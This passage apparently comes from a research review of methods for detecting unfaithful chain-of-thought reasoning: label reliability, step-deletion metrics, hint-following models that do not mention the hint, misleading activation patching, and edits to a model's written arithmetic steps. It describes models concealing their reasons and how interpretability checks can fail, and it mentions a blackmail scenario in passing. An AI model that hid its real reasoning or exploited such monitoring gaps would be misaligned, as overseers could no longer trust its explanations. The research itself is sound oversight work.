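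The labels are also correlated with whether the answer is right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69 percent of the "unfaithful" labels belong to wrong answers. The paper's scores give the chance that a detection method ranks a random unfaithful text above a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking wrong answers above right ones scored 0.70, at least as well as every purpose-built metric tested. An AI judge scored higher, at 0.78, which might be expected because the labels also come from reading. Among wrong answers alone, the judge fell to 0.68 and no metric did detectably better than chance. Part of the circuit detector's success might similarly come from signs that an answer is wrong.

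A metric based on deleting steps scored 0.35, so answers tended to depend more on the written steps in texts labeled unfaithful than in those labeled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. That is plausible, but the metric and the labels could also disagree because the labels are wrong.

They therefore repeated the test on texts in which a model had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and the metric again rated the unfaithful texts as more faithful than the faithful ones. As they acknowledge, the faithful texts in this comparison came from problems the model could already solve, so deleting a step was unlikely to matter. The hint labels are also uncertain. When the researchers asked the same questions again without the hint, the model solved 59 percent of them, so many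 of the switches might have happened anyway.

In another experiment, Angdembay and colleagues gave models the correct answer and told them to write a justification. Probes could distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions, but the same probes did not work on the human-labeled texts. The researchers conclude that justifications written on request may be a poor substitute for natural unfaithfulness. But the origin of these justifications is better known than that of the human-labeled texts, because the model certainly had the answer before it began to write. The probes' failure on the human-labeled texts could just as well be evidence against the human labels.

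### Interventions that mislead

Interventions do not depend on anyone's impression of the text, but they can still mislead. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway, making a representation appear to matter when it does not.

A tiny network illustrates the problem. For an input x, its three units hold x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x and the first unit has no influence on it. Suppose a researcher takes a direction in which the first two units rise together equally, and copies the value along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3. The units change from 3, 0, 3 to 4, 1, 3, and the output changes from 3 to 5. The network normally relies on the third unit alone and never produces the state 4, 1, 3 on its own,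 but the researcher would naturally conclude from this result that the direction carries the input to the output.

Disabling a component can also make it seem unimportant when it normally matters, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss.

Several causal explanations can also fit the same interventions. Suppose a network holds three numbers in separate units and adds them all at once, so that 3, 4 and 5 give 12. One explanation is that it adds 3 and 4 first, and another is that it adds 4 and 5 first. If a researcher copies in the first two units from a run with 10, 20 and 30, the output becomes 35, as the first explanation predicts. If she copies in the last two units instead, it becomes 53, as the second predicts. Both explanations pass, although the network never computes either intermediate sum.

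### When an edit changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues at Brown University found that editing a chain of thought can change how a model uses it. They had GPT-OSS 20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in written steps, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number changed to match. On average, it matched only 39 percent of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original, unedited sum about half the time.

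The model might rely on its written steps until somebody tampers with them, in which case the usual conclusion, that it often does not rely on them, would be wrong. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unedited sums and imposed these patterns on the model while it read the edited text. The table shows the results for one addition step.

| Attention pattern | Next number followed the edit |
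|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Imposed from other edited sums | 14.7% |
| Imposed from unedited sums | 73.3% |

The patterns from edited sums serve as a control, showing that not every imposed pattern makes the model follow the edit. The model apparently detected the altered digit and shifted its attention away from it. When Kang and colleagues instead patched the edit into a single layer, the model mostly followed it if that layer was in the middle, but not if it was earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, and that the model has already selected a number by the late layers.

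The experiment combined edited text with attention from unedited text, a state the model would not normally produce, so the 73.3 percent figure is not a clean measure of how much the model ordinarily relies on its text. The effect was also weaker in most of the other steps where it appeared. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to treat an unchanged answer after an edit as proof that the model ignores its text.

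When the model was allowed to continue freely, it openly corrected the planted error in 73 percent of the 60 texts that Kang and colleagues read. It may have redone the sum, or it may already have known the answer and changed the text to fit. Both explanations predict the same words, so the corrections don't show which is right. Kang and colleagues mention efforts to develop interventions that disturb a model's representations less. Edits that the model could plausibly have written itself, like the resampled sentences in the blackmail scenario, might also help because they are harder for it to notice.
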